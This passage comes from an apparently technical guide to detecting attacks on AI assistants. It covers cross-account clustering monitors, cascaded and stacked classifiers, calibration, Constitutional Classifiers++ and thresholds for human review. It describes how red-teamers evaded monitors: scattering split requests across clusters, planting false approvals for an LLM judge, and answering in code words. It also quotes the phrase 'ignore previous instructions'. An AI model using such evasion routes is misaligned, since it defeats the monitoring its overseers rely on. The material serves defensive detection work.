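An attacker can change cards and addresses, but the accounts still have to carry out the parts of one task. Brown and colleagues built their monitor on the idea that these parts retain subtle features of the overall goal. The monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
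2. An embedding model computes an embedding of the conversation so far.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, a group of similar conversations from any account. If the closest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious entries, without exact duplicates and in order of score.
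5. The system adds up the k highest scores in the list. It calls an LLM judge if the sum exceeds a threshold and at least k earlier entries exceed a minimum score. It also calls the judge if the new request is itself highly suspicious, though not enough for an outright refusal.
6. The judge reads the new request together with the most suspicious entries from other conversations, then allows or refuses the request.

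Suppose five accounts each send one of the pupil's requests for parts of a forbidden *Macbeth* essay, with the scores used earlier, 0.1 to 0.5. No single account's history would reveal the pattern. If all five requests fall in one cluster and k is 3, the three highest scores add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. With a threshold of 1.1 and a minimum score of 0.15, the system would send the requests to the judge, which could recognise them as parts of an essay.

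The minimum score prevents one or two alarming requests from pushing a whole cluster over the threshold. The judge is also instructed to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than similar offensive steps in several sessions. It is told that the entries are untrusted text and that a mention of vulnerabilities or patching is not a reason to refuse.

### Why cluster centres save work

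Comparing two embeddings of d numbers takes about d multiplications. With N past conversations and M clusters, the options differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Multiplications for each new request | With d = 1,000, N = 1 million and M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild all clusters | About d × N² | 1,000 trillion |
| Compare with every past conversation | d × N | 1 billion |
| Compare with every cluster centre | d × M | 1 million |

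The system also has to sort the M similarities, which adds little work. Updating a centre is simple too, since a running average, for instance, requires only the old centre, the new embedding and the number of entries. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, the stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than conversations. If the similarity threshold is so strict that most requests start new clusters, M approaches N and the parts of an attack end up in different clusters. If it is too loose, a cluster mixes unrelated subjects and its centre represents none of them well. The researchers tuned this threshold, along with another for merging clusters that repeatedly attract the same conversations.

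### How well it worked on simulated traffic

The researchers inserted distributed attacks into a stream of benign conversations from published collections of coding-agent and web-agent activity. They tested 50 attack tasks, all hacking exercises, and repeated the test five times with new benign samples. Benign conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1 in one setting and 100 to 1 in another. The baseline was the standard monitor alone. Both systems used GPT-4.1 mini with the same safety policy, which forbade hacking exercises but allowed defensive security work.

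| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last four rows allow the fairest comparisons because the two monitors have either the same false-alarm rate or the same detection rate. Linking accounts caught 11 percentage points more campaigns at the same false-alarm rate, the equivalent of five or six of the 50 tasks, and halved the false alarms at the same detection rate. But even a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean refusals in about 290 honest conversations a day if the hypothetical assistant has 20,000 daily.

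Time to detection is the number of harmful steps an attacker completes before the monitor refuses one. In the busier stream, at the setting that caught 85.0% of campaigns, the monitor that links accounts had a delay of 25.4 steps on the paper's main measure. A standard monitor caught 68.3% of campaigns, with a delay of 37.2 steps. The claim that the linking monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier is based on this difference. The measure counts a missed campaign as detected at its end, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than from detecting the same ones sooner.

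About 99% of requests took almost no longer than with the standard monitor, because they needed only an embedding and a comparison with cluster centres. The remaining 1% or so had to wait for the judge. For the assistant, that would be about 1,000 slower requests a day. This comparison is for a service that already runs a language model to score every request, so an operator who now uses only a small classifier would notice a larger delay.

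Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show by how much, because its figures for the two streams use different false-alarm rates. The standard monitor evaluates each conversation separately, so more traffic should not change its detection rate or false-alarm rate. But as traffic grows, a cluster collects more honest requests that look suspicious.

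Suppose 1% of honest requests about *Macbeth* score at least 0.5. A cluster of 100 honest requests contains one of these on average, but a cluster of 10,000 contains about 100, so its three highest scores will add up to at least 1.5 even if nobody is attacking. We would instead compare the number of high-scoring requests with the number expected for a cluster of that size. An attack that adds 25 of them would be obvious in the small cluster, where about one is expected. In the large cluster, the standard deviation is about 10, so 25 extra are only 2.5 standard deviations above average. A service with 10,000 clusters of that size would see dozens of equally large excesses by chance.

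Several features of the simulation may have made detection easier than it would be on a real service. One program produced all the attacks, so their parts may resemble one another more than they would if they came from different attackers. The benign collections probably contain few conversations from professional penetration testers, who would be the honest users hardest to distinguish from attackers. The simulation also had only 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, and a large service would have many more.

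### Deliberate attempts to evade the monitor

Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which real attackers normally can't. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter related requests among neighbouring clusters and delay a review. The final version therefore draws evidence from a set of related clusters instead of just the nearest. The testers also found that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's list too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and showed the judge only the highest-scoring entries.

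Some testers planted false approvals in their requests to mislead the judge. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. A judge that reads many accounts also reads text from many potential attackers, so every entry is another chance to manipulate it.

The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of a prompt after switching accounts. It flagged their requests more often as related text accumulated in other sessions. More text from the same conversation helped at first but made little difference beyond about 8,000 tokens.

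### What the companies' reports disclose

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how investigators noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and reconstructed the operation against thirty victims from separate sessions. An online monitor is meant to connect such sessions while an attack is still in progress.

The September 2026 report describes many more cases, and several of them reveal how Anthropic connected the accounts or learned of the operation:

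- Shared infrastructure connected two groups of accounts that wrote briefings about Chinese dissidents. In a related investigation, two of three surveillance operations used the same commercial VPN exit. That link is weak by itself, since unrelated customers use the same exits, but the operations also had similar aims.
- An influence operation aimed at Iranians had no shared account infrastructure and no visible coordination. Its members used the same AI agent platform and followed the same procedures in every workspace, and Anthropic linked them to one political organisation.
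- Outside tips led to two operations. Researchers who track the Wagner Group alerted Anthropic to a propaganda account in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a tip that led to a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

In another case, an Iranian developer of surveillance tools divided the work among 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic does not explain how it linked the 16 organisations. For many other cases, it mentions only internal detections or investigations.

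Linking accounts also affects how well a ban works. When Anthropic closed the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one.

OpenAI publishes similar reports. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, count more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The company bans the accounts and shares some findings with other companies, as in the Kenyan case. Sharing is important because an attacker may use several providers, each of which sees only part of the attack.

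Such reports show that coordinated attacks happen and that investigators can find some of them, but not how many attacks the companies missed. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 has the same limitation, because it includes only accounts that the company had banned. The known cases may also overrepresent careless attackers. If most of the campaigns in a report shared payment cards, for example, that may be because attackers who used separate cards escaped detection.

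An operator who links accounts by both identity traces and shared content can make a rough estimate of how many campaigns both methods missed. Suppose identity traces reveal 20 campaigns and shared content reveals 15, including six of those 20, or 30%. If shared content reveals 30% of all campaigns, there are about 50 in total. The two methods together found 29, so they missed about 21. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that the two methods find campaigns independently, but a careless attacker is probably easier to find by both, in which case the true number of missed campaigns is higher.

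### False links

Similar requests from different accounts don't confirm that the accounts are linked if the same harmless event could have caused both the requests and the matching identity traces. For example, thirty pupils who open accounts during the same lesson share a network address, a type of device, a starting time and an essay question. The lesson explains all four matches, but an operator who treated them as independent evidence would be almost certain of a coordinated attack.

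Popular tasks can make unrelated accounts look like part of an attack, even when the accounts share no identity traces. When a software company announces a serious vulnerability, thousands of administrators may ask on the same day how it works and whether their systems are exposed. Their requests are similar, somewhat suspicious and spread over unrelated accounts, which is the same pattern the monitor uses to detect attacks. The entries given to Brown and colleagues' judge include a session identifier but no account identifier, so ten sessions by one honest engineer could also look like evidence from ten sources. We would add a pseudonymous account identifier to each entry.

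How requests relate to each other can help distinguish a divided task from a popular one. Pupils in a class mostly ask for the same things, whereas accounts in a decomposition attack tend to request different parts of one task. Repeated requests can also be part of an attack, because a distillation campaign may send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. The February post gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. An honest analyst could easily write the same prompt, so only the requests' volume, coordination and narrow focus on one capability reveal the campaign.

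Groups can also grow through chains of weak links. If an attacker connects once from a university network with 5,000 users, a system that links all accounts sharing an address will put all 5,000 in the attacker's group. The operator can avoid this by giving a trace less weight the more accounts share it, and by requiring more than one kind of link before adding an account to a group.

Resellers create the opposite problem, because many people may share one account. The September report describes an account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Linking this account to others by payment or network would reveal the reseller's business but not which customer sent each request. The same applies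 to the proxy accounts used by Alibaba, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Stolen credentials can make victims look like accomplices. One attacker in the report rotated among API keys (codes that give software access to a model) that he had found exposed online, which mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. A detector that linked these accounts by his network address would correctly show that one person was using them all, but banning them would punish the companies he had stolen from. The operator should instead replace the keys and separate his requests from the owners' usual traffic.

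Accounts can be correctly linked even when only some of them took part in an attack. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was developing software for armed drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A detector that scored only the group would have flagged all nine, although those eight would have been cleared on their own requests. We would score each account and its group separately, so that a reviewer can see whether the case against an account rests on what its user did or on its connections.

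## Ordering the checks, combining the scores and choosing the response

For a single request, the operator may have a pattern match, a classifier score, the similarity to a stored attack, and scores for the conversation, the account and the account's group. The operator has to combine these results into one verdict and choose one response, preferably without running every check on every request.

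### Five ways to combine checks

In the table, s₁ to sₙ are the scores from n checks and t₁ to tₙ are their thresholds.

| Rule | When it flags a request | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check blocks | s₁ ≥ t₁ or s₂ ≥ t₂ or … or sₙ ≥ tₙ | Benign traffic, to set each threshold | Every check adds its own false alarms |
| All checks must agree | s₁ ≥ t₁ and s₂ ≥ t₂ and … and sₙ ≥ tₙ | Attacks and benign traffic | An attack that evades one check gets through |
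| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ t | Labelled attacks and benign requests with scores from every check | A check with exaggerated scores drowns out the rest |
| Stacking | The output of a small model trained on the scores ≥ t | More labelled examples, none of them from the checks' own training data | The model learns chance patterns and goes out of date when a check changes |
| Cascade | The first check passes the request on and the last one flags it | Labelled examples of what reaches each stage | Later checks never receive the attacks that the first one misses |

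Blocking when any single check fires works well for checks that almost never raise false alarms, such as a search for a canary token. Requiring checks to agree suits severe responses better. Both rules ignore how far a score is above or below its threshold, but a weighted sum takes that distance into account.

A weighted sum usually works better with log-odds than with probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one check gives a request a 0.5 probability of being an attack, which favours neither conclusion, and another gives it 0.999. The average of the probabilities is 0.75. The average of the log-odds is 3.45, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97, so the strong evidence has more influence on the result.

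Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) use the simpler method in *GuardNet*, averaging the probabilities from three small neural networks and flagging a prompt if the average exceeds 0.65. The combination had an F1 score of 0.92 on 50 artificial prompts, compared with 0.87 for the most precise of the three networks, but a few prompts could account for that difference. The combination's AUC was only 0.75 on 200 prompts from another source.

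Stacking replaces the fixed sum with a trained model, often logistic regression. With two checks whose logits are z₁ and z₂, it could calculate

log-odds of an attack = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₁z₂

The last term lets the weight of one check depend on the other. If z₂ comes from the account's history, for example, the model can learn to give a suspicious phrase less weight when it comes from a security trainer than from an account with no such history. A plain weighted sum gives the phrase the same weight in both cases.

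The stacked model must learn from requests that the checks did not see in training. A classifier is almost perfectly accurate on its own training data, so the stacked model would otherwise give it too much weight. The usual fix is to divide the data into five parts, train the classifier on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every part has scores. Even so, a larger model can overfit more easily, and some of GovTech's weighted sums probably overfit too.

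### Two systems in which any check can block

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, December 2025) describes a system that blocks a prompt if any stage flags it. The most effective stage is a simple linear classifier that assigns weights to the words in the prompt. The other stages include an attack store, two pretrained classifiers (one for toxic language, one for jailbreaks), hand-written patterns and ShieldGemma, a safety model from Google.

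Rao and colleagues treat "benign" as the positive class, which makes their published figures easy to misread. Their "specificity" is the share of attacks blocked, which is 96.5% for the word classifier. The table converts their results to the usual terms.

| Stages in use | Attacks blocked | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 96.5% | 13.0% |
| Pretrained pair | 50.6% | 5.5% |
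| ShieldGemma | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Pretrained pair and attack store | 50.6% | Not reported |
| Pretrained pair, attack store, patterns and ShieldGemma | 65.7% | Not reported |
| Word classifier, pretrained pair and attack store | 96.5% | Not reported |

On these figures, the attack store added nothing to the pretrained pair, and the store and the pair together added nothing to the word classifier. Since any stage can block a prompt, the combination's false-alarm rate is at least the word classifier's 13%, which for the hypothetical assistant means about 13,000 honest requests a day. Rao and colleagues nevertheless write that their classifier rarely blocks benign prompts, apparently because they took the 96.5% to describe benign prompts.

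They also report that no attack succeeded against the last combination in the table. It let 51 of 1,456 attacks through, but the model behind it gave no forbidden answers to them. That model seems to have resisted most attacks on its own, since only 15 of the 719 attacks that reached it succeeded when the pipeline consisted of just the pretrained pair and the attack store.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for combining checks, because it reports the protection and the loss of usefulness for each part of Meta's system and for the whole. One part is Prompt Guard 2, the small encoder discussed earlier, which scans user messages and tool results. The other is AlignmentCheck, in which a large language model compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. If an agent asked to plan a beach holiday starts summarising the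 user's private messages for a stranger's website, AlignmentCheck should detect the change of goal even if no suspicious phrase caused it.

The researchers replayed records of ten language models working on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, with and without injections. They counted a session as flagged if either part raised an alarm. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without being stopped.

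| Protection | Successful attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The combination stopped 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but it also interrupted 11% of the tasks that the agents would have completed. AlignmentCheck caused nearly all of this loss. For an operator who already runs AlignmentCheck, adding Prompt Guard 2 is worthwhile because it stops about 40% of the attacks that still succeed and lowers utility by only 0.4 percentage points. Adding AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2 stops many more attacks but lowers utility by 4.3 points. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that can transfer money, but not for one that only summarises recipes.

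All the injections in this test used the same template, and the attackers could not react to the defence. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard 2 may do worse against more varied attacks.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A score is calibrated if about 80% of the requests scored 0.8 are attacks, for example. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Most items concerned harmful content such as hate speech, and only some were jailbreaks, but an LLM judge for attacks produces its scores in the same way.

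The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logit z by a constant T:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Hu's values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A raw score of 99% becomes 85% with T = 2.7 and 62% with T = 9.0. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

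Temperature scaling doesn't make a single check better at finding attacks, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. It matters when the operator combines checks. In an equal-weight sum of logits, a judge that needs T = 9.0 would outweigh a well-calibrated classifier. Fitting the weights to labelled data has the same effect as dividing by T, so a fitted sum of logits or a stacked model does not need temperature scaling first.

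A well-calibrated model can still be poor at detection. OLMo, the best calibrated of the five models in Hu's main ranking, missed 54% of harmful items. Llama 3.1, the worst calibrated, was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items but far too confident on benign ones, and it flagged 85% of the benign items. An operator should therefore examine harmful and benign items separately.

The operator must also correct for the base rate. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark in which half the items are attacks, and it gives a request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The assistant's base rate is 0.1%, so the odds there are

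9/1 × 1/999 = 9/999

which is a probability of 0.9%. Without this correction, the operator would overestimate the probability a hundredfold.

All of this requires labelled examples, which an operator may not have for a new kind of traffic. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covers alternatives that need no labelled validation set, including contextual and batch calibration. We would use these methods only until reviewers have labelled enough real requests.

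### A cascade on the running example

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only where the cheap one is suspicious:

```
if screen(request) < t₁:
    allow
else if judge(request) < t₂:
    allow
else:
    flag
```

This makes the same decisions as requiring both checks to agree, but the operator doesn't pay for the judge when its answer cannot change the outcome.

Suppose the assistant's screen catches 95% of attacks and also sends 5% of benign requests to the judge. That is a high false-alarm rate, but the screen doesn't refuse anyone. The judge catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the benign requests.

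| Stage | Attacks | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,900 |
| Sent to the judge | 95 | 4,995 |
| Flagged by the judge | About 86 | About 50 |

The judge handles 5,090 requests. If one judge call costs 20 times as much as one screening, the total cost is 100,000 + 20 × 5,090 = 201,800 units, compared with 2,000,000 for judging every request. About 63% of the flags are right.

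The estimate of 50 false alarms is too low if the operator measured the judge's 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The screen has already cleared recipe requests and holiday plans, so the harmless prompts that reach the judge are ones that look suspicious, such as those from a security trainer, a novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses. SelfDefend, the judge model mentioned earlier, was far more likely to flag harmless prompts if they contained alarming words.

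A judge that flags 1% of all benign traffic flags 999 requests. If all of these are among the 4,995 that the screen passes to the judge, the judge's false-alarm rate on those requests is 20%, and the cascade prevents no false alarms.

| Judge's false-alarm rate on what it receives | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 63% |
| 5% | 250 | 26% |
| 10% | 500 | 15% |
| 20% | 999 | 8% |

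The cascade still uses about 90% less computation in all four cases. To find out which row applies, the operator has to test the judge on benign requests that the screen has passed on to it.

The cascade cannot catch more than 95 attacks, however good the judge is. Lowering the screen's threshold raises this limit but sends more requests to the judge. It may also lengthen the wait, since those requests go through both checks. CodeShield, a part of LlamaFirewall that checks model-written code for security flaws, has this structure. Its first stage takes about 60 milliseconds and settles about 90% of cases, while the rest can take more than 300 milliseconds in total.

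In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) first check each request with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of Google's Gemini model. The system allows the request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. It sends the request to a language model only if the score falls between the two. This avoids language model calls on obvious attacks as well as on obviously harmless requests, but the language model can no longer correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

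On requests for help with cyberattacks, sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, but the error bars were wide, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The saving is clearer, because one version had a slightly lower measured error than running the language model on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

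*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive systems that protect Claude against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

- The oldest has one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers evaded it by scattering a request through a long text, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless without the prompt.
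- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing, so the code words are easier to recognise.
- The two-stage cascade puts a classifier about a third as expensive in front of the exchange classifier. About 10% of traffic reaches the second stage.
- The final system uses a linear probe as the first stage. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and about 5.5% of traffic goes on to an external classifier.

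For requests that reach the second stage, the final system combines both logits instead of discarding the probe's:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the systems. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

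| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from a newer, more efficient classifier. Cascading itself saved less because the first stage still had to run on everything, which took 77% of the total compute. A probe avoids most of this first-stage compute by reusing activations that Claude has already computed.

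The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. At the rate testers found vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 on average, so finding only one in the final system would be unsurprising even if it were no more secure. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using considerable effort and automated tools.

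Another experiment shows more directly that the parts complement each other. The researchers replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing and set every detector to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. At that rate, the probe and the external classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than two external classifiers together, and their scores were less correlated than those of the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and external classifier.

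Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic, in a trial that ran alongside the live service. At that rate, the hypothetical assistant would refuse 50 requests a day, and some of those refusals would be justified. But Anthropic's system looks for a narrow range of weapons-related content, and a detector for every kind of attack would probably refuse more. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifier did, so the refusal rate for scientists could be much higher than the average over all traffic.

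### Signals that are missing or late

A check may have no result because the judge timed out, the account is new or the customer doesn't allow the provider to store conversations. A common programming mistake is to record a missing score as zero. Suppose the operator gives the classifier a weight of 0.6 and the account history a weight of 0.4, and flags totals of 0.6 or more. A request with a classifier score of 0.9 and no history would total 0.54 and pass, as if the account had a clean record.

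If a score's absence is unrelated to attacks, it should have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged. In a sum of log likelihood ratios, the operator adds zero for the missing score. In a weighted average of probabilities, the operator should divide the weighted sum by the total weight of the checks that returned a score, which gives 0.9 here. A stacked model can take a yes-or-no input for each check that shows whether its score is missing. But attackers may cause the absence, for example by sending text so long that the judge times out, so the operator should measure how often each score is missing for attacks and for benign requests.

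The software must also distinguish "no attack found" from "the check failed". Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks. In its agent monitoring, Snowflake, a cloud data company, records dropped inputs, empty responses and unreadable model outputs as failures rather than benign results, and requeues them if another attempt might succeed.

The operator should decide in advance how to handle requests when the assistant's judge is down. In a one-hour outage, about 208 benign requests and four attacks will be waiting for it. Allowing them all lets the attacks through, and refusing them all blocks the benign ones. For a chatbot without tools, we would allow the requests and check them later. For an agent about to make a payment, we would hold the payment until the judge is working again.

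Some evidence arrives only after the service has answered. Another account may complete an attack pattern a day later, or someone may discover that a web page is malicious. Snowflake plans to feed alerts from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which works offline, into its own detector as additional context. To use late evidence, the operator needs to store each verdict with an identifier, the scores available at the time and any actions that followed. The system can then recalculate the score, cancel pending actions and delete notes from the malicious page.

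A stacked model should train only on the scores that were available when each decision was made. If its training data include late signals, such as an alert that arrived the next day, the model learns to rely on information it won't have when it decides.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An operator who can only allow or block needs one threshold for everything. With more kinds of response, the operator can act on weak evidence without doing much harm to honest users.

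| Response | Evidence that can justify it | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request | Any weak signal | None at first, but someone may later read the text |
| Add friction, such as a confirmation or a delay | One moderate signal | A few seconds lost |
| Limit tools or withhold a document | Signs of an injection in outside material | The task may fail |
| Refuse the request | Strong evidence about this request | No answer |
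| Send the case to a person | Possible serious harm and unclear evidence | A delay, and a stranger reads the conversation |
| Suspend the account | Several independent signs, confirmed by a person | No access |

The response should also target the source of the attack. If the recipe page contains an injection, the system should act against the page, since the user has done nothing wrong. LlamaFirewall drops a page from the agent's input if Prompt Guard 2 flags it, and stops the agent if AlignmentCheck finds that the agent's goal has changed. The version of Prompt Guard 2 described in *RAISED* (2026) replaces the flagged tool result with a short notice that it contained an injection, then lets the agent continue. The user loses the whole recipe, but the agent can look for another one. Removing only the suspicious sentence would save the recipe but might leave part of the attack in place.

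Unlike logging, a refusal lets attackers learn which version of a prompt failed. To limit this, the operator can slow an account down after several refusals. Suspending an account requires much stronger evidence, because a wrongful ban harms the user far more than a refused request does.

### Thresholds from costs

If a request is an attack with probability p, acting on it is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

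p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

Here B is the damage that the response prevents if the request is an attack, and C is the harm it does if the request is honest. The probability must be calibrated and corrected for the base rate, or the formula will give the wrong answer.

Suppose an attack causes 100 units of damage. A confirmation step stops half of all attacks, so B is 50. Refusing stops 90%, so B is 90. Suspending the account also prevents later attacks, which raises B to 300. These figures are invented, as are those for the harm to honest users.

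| Response | B | C | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | 50 | 1 | 2% | From 2% to 18% |
| Refuse | 90 | 10 | 10% | From 18% to 83% |
| Suspend | 300 | 1,000 | 77% | Above 83% |

If a request has a 12% chance of being an attack, refusing it would be better than ignoring it, but asking for confirmation would be better still. Refusal becomes better than confirmation when the chance of an attack exceeds 9/(9 + 40), or about 18%, where 9 is the extra harm of refusing a legitimate request and 40 is the extra benefit of refusing an attack.

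Costs can also help an operator choose between detectors. Hu uses the formula

cost per item = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Under this formula, OLMo was the best choice when at most 5% of items were harmful, even though it missed more than half of them, because it raised few false alarms. Higher values of λ favoured models that missed less.

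The assistant's original classifier catches 90 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. The cascade catches 4.5 fewer attacks on average and raises 949 fewer false alarms, optimistically assuming that the judge wrongly flags 1% of the benign requests it receives. The classifier alone is therefore preferable only if missing an attack is at least 211 times as bad as a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 10% instead, the cascade raises only about 500 fewer false alarms, and the break-even ratio falls to 111.

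### Thresholds from the reviewers' time

Reviewers' time is another limit. At two minutes per alert, reviewers with four and a half hours a day can read about 135, but the classifier alone produces 1,089. They could raise its threshold until it produces about 135. Under the normal distributions used earlier, those alerts would include 66 attacks and about 70 false alarms. With the cascade, they could review 86 attacks and 50 false alarms in the same time, if its judge achieves the 1%.

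If the reviewers need ten minutes for each alert, they can read only 27 a day. Unread alerts give no protection, so a growing queue has the same effect as raising the threshold, even though nobody decided to raise it. The reviewers should read alerts in order of expected harm, and the system can respond automatically to those they can't reach, for example by asking for confirmation.

Some systems send the cases the model is least certain about to a person. Hu tested this by removing the least confident half of each model's verdicts. The error rate on the remaining verdicts fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma, another of the six models, but was still 25% for OLMo. Many of OLMo's mistakes were confident, so this rule would never send them to a person. For attacks that could do serious damage, we would also send some confident verdicts for review.

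### Why an alert needs context

Snowflake's review of 610 flagged agent sessions from its own staff shows what reviewers are likely to find.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flags were confirmed, and the share would be 8% even if all 28 unresolved cases were real. At two minutes per flag, the review would have taken about 20 hours, or roughly an hour per confirmed case. Snowflake says these figures do not estimate accuracy in production. They also don't measure what the detector missed, because it selected the sessions.

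Most of the flagged sessions involved legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting and reviewing defences. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of which sessions were real attacks. To decide, reviewers needed the original request, the agent's actions in order, evidence of authorisation and the outcome. If an alert quotes only "ignore previous instructions", the security trainer looks like an attacker. If it also includes the request for a slide and shows that the account belongs to a training company, a reviewer can clear it in seconds.

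The detector can use the same context before it alerts a reviewer. In another trial, Snowflake's two-stage system examined about 6,000 sessions of the company's security testers. The first assessment found risky activity by every tester. After the system considered what they were permitted to test, it issued no alerts. Among about 12,000 records of ordinary engineers' agents, it flagged three users. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for everyone in a shared workspace. The other two flags were false alarms caused by software development that looked like network mapping.

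Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 agent records a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which produces at most 36 alerts. That number is manageable, but Snowflake plans to offer the system to its customers and does not report what share of attacks it detects. Its trial with security testers shows that taking authorisation into account can remove false alarms, but it does not show that the system would notice a thief using a tester's account. We would therefore record which systems each tester may attack and on which dates, and still raise an alert for anything outside those limits.

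## Testing the combined detector

Snowflake's trial with its own security testers counted false alarms but not missed attacks. An operator needs both numbers before relying on a detector. We would run the test in this order:

1. Group near-copies together, then split the groups by attack family, date and account.
2. Set the thresholds on one part of the data, at a false-alarm rate that the reviewers can handle.
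3. Measure on another part how many attack campaigns the detector catches, and how early.
4. Remove one signal at a time and measure again at the same false-alarm rate.
5. Test on attack families and dates that played no part in development.
6. Let people who know how the detector works attack it.
7. Run the detector on live traffic and review a random sample of what it doesn't flag.

### Splitting the data

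Attackers copy and edit each other's prompts, so a random split usually puts versions of the same attack in both the training and test sets. A detector can then score well by recognising old attacks. This helps an attack store most, so it may score higher than a classifier that is better at detecting new attacks.

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports this effect in malware detection. When near-duplicates were removed from collections of malware files converted into images, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on the four collections with substantial overlap between training and test data. It did not fall measurably on the two with little or no overlap.

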